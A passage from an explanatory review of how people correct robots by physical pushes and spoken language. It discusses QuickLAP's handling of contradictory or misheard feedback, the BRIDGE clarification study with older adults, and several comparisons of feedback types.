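One participant said "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it. QuickLAP applies its usual formula to such contradictions, with no separate step to detect them, so the outcome depends on the language model's confidence.

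Suppose the nudge in the worked example lowers the distance from the cones by 0.3 instead of raising it. The nudge alone would reduce the weight on cones from 1 to 0.7. With a confident reading of "Stay away from the cones!", the weight still rises to 2.17, nearly as high as if the driver had steered the right way. With the vaguer "Stay away!", the two signals nearly cancel and the weight ends at 1.03.

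Abi Nader and colleagues report that the method avoided a wrong update when the participant steered incorrectly. But a driver can also say "left" and mean "right". If the words are clear, the update will follow them even if the driver steered correctly. If the words are vague, the average may not change the car's behavior usefully, and the driver will not know why.

Another participant pronounced "cone" as "coin", but the language model still interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coins. A confident misreading would do more harm. If the model marked only puddles as relevant when the driver meant cones, the weight on cones would hardly change, however clearly the driver had steered away from them. The weight on puddles could rise by up to 1, the cap of five times 0.2. The method assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and the researchers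 say that both this assumption and contradictory input need proper tests.

A robot could instead check what it hears before learning from it. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) does this for software agents in text-based environments. The agent treats a spoken or written correction as a hypothesis until its observations or an active check confirm or contradict it. This works for a claim that a camera can verify, such as "there is a cone on the left", but not for a wish, such as the driver wanting to avoid cones. When a stated wish and a push disagree strongly, the robot should therefore ask.

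### Speaking to a robot that is touching someone

The BRIDGE system can ask people to clarify their spoken requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it with 18 people aged 74 to 90 in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. A robot scratched their forearm, fed them applesauce and wiped their arm with a dry washcloth, and they could change its position, speed or force by speaking. A language model, GPT-4.1, turned each request into a change to the planned motion, and the robot either confirmed the change aloud or asked what the person meant. It asked for clarification of 17 per cent of what people said.

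The researchers compared BRIDGE with a silent version that made the same kinds of change, and with a baseline that paused when people spoke and then carried on as before. People rated BRIDGE as more interactive than the silent version. They were also more confident that it had understood them, and they found it easier to tell what had changed. Speech did not improve their ratings of task success or control over the robot. All 18 participants preferred BRIDGE, though one thought the confirmations could become annoying over time.

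In the washcloth task, many people believed that the baseline robot had adjusted its pressure as they asked, although it had changed nothing. Its pause after each request may have added to this impression. Changes in force can be hard to judge, so a person's report of a successful correction is weak evidence unless a sensor also measured the force.

The robot took an average of 1.7 seconds to apply each requested change. It paused while doing so, but only after the person had finished speaking. At its top speed of 0.1 metres per second, it could travel 20 centimetres during a two-second sentence. This delay is acceptable for moving a scratching tool up the person's arm, but too long for someone the robot is hurting, who would still need a stop button or the strength to push the robot's arm away.

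BRIDGE changes the current motion but does not learn lasting preferences. The study did not test guiding the robot by hand, so it cannot show whether participants would have found that easier. Speech could matter most for people who cannot reach or move an arm, but the participants came from an independent living community, and the researchers did not select them for such difficulties.

### What other comparisons can say

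No published study seems to have had the same people correct the same robot by touch alone, by speech alone and by both. Several studies have made part of this comparison.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. Corrections, which replace a stretch of behaviour with a better one, were the closest to a push, and descriptions, which give a value to a type of situation and action, were the closest to a spoken explanation. Descriptions generally produced the best results and still worked well when the researchers added errors. Combining all six kinds matched the best single kind in one environment but did no better than average in another, so adding more kinds of feedback does not always help.

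All of this feedback was simulated. A program produced the descriptions by sorting situations and actions into up to 10,000 groups and giving each group its average true reward. A person who says "keep away from the cones" gives less complete and less exact information. The result suggests that general statements can be more informative than single corrections, but the simulation did not test how well people would make such statements.

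In *Show or Tell?* (2020), people taught other people by demonstrating a task or by text chat. Demonstrations were more reliable when teacher and learner saw different things, while language was more precise when it succeeded. But many teachers who used chat named the most valuable objects immediately and mentioned the worthless ones late or never. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found that artificial agents learned easy tasks better from demonstrations and harder ones better from language. Neither result transfers directly to a brief push, because a demonstration shows a complete behaviour.

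Studies of touch tend to leave out speech. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, eight people found hand guidance less work than a joystick or gestures, and it succeeded most often on tasks that depended on contact or orientation. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combined several kinds of feedback from 15 people, also without speech.

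Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Yell at Your Robot*, suggest using touch in place of spoken corrections. When a person pushes the robot, software estimates the motion they intended and converts it into text. It can add this text to the language model's prompts for later planning, so nobody has to describe the push. The researchers tested this only as a proof of concept. A description of the motion also would not include the person's reason for pushing.

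When people can choose, many combine touch and speech. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), 12 people used voice, gesture and touch to control a robotic structure with moving shelves, and eight ended up preferring a combination. For example, someone could point at an object out of reach, say "move down", take the object and then double-tap the shelf to send it away. Many of the participants' short commands, such as "higher" and "lower", were rough substitutes for moving something by hand.
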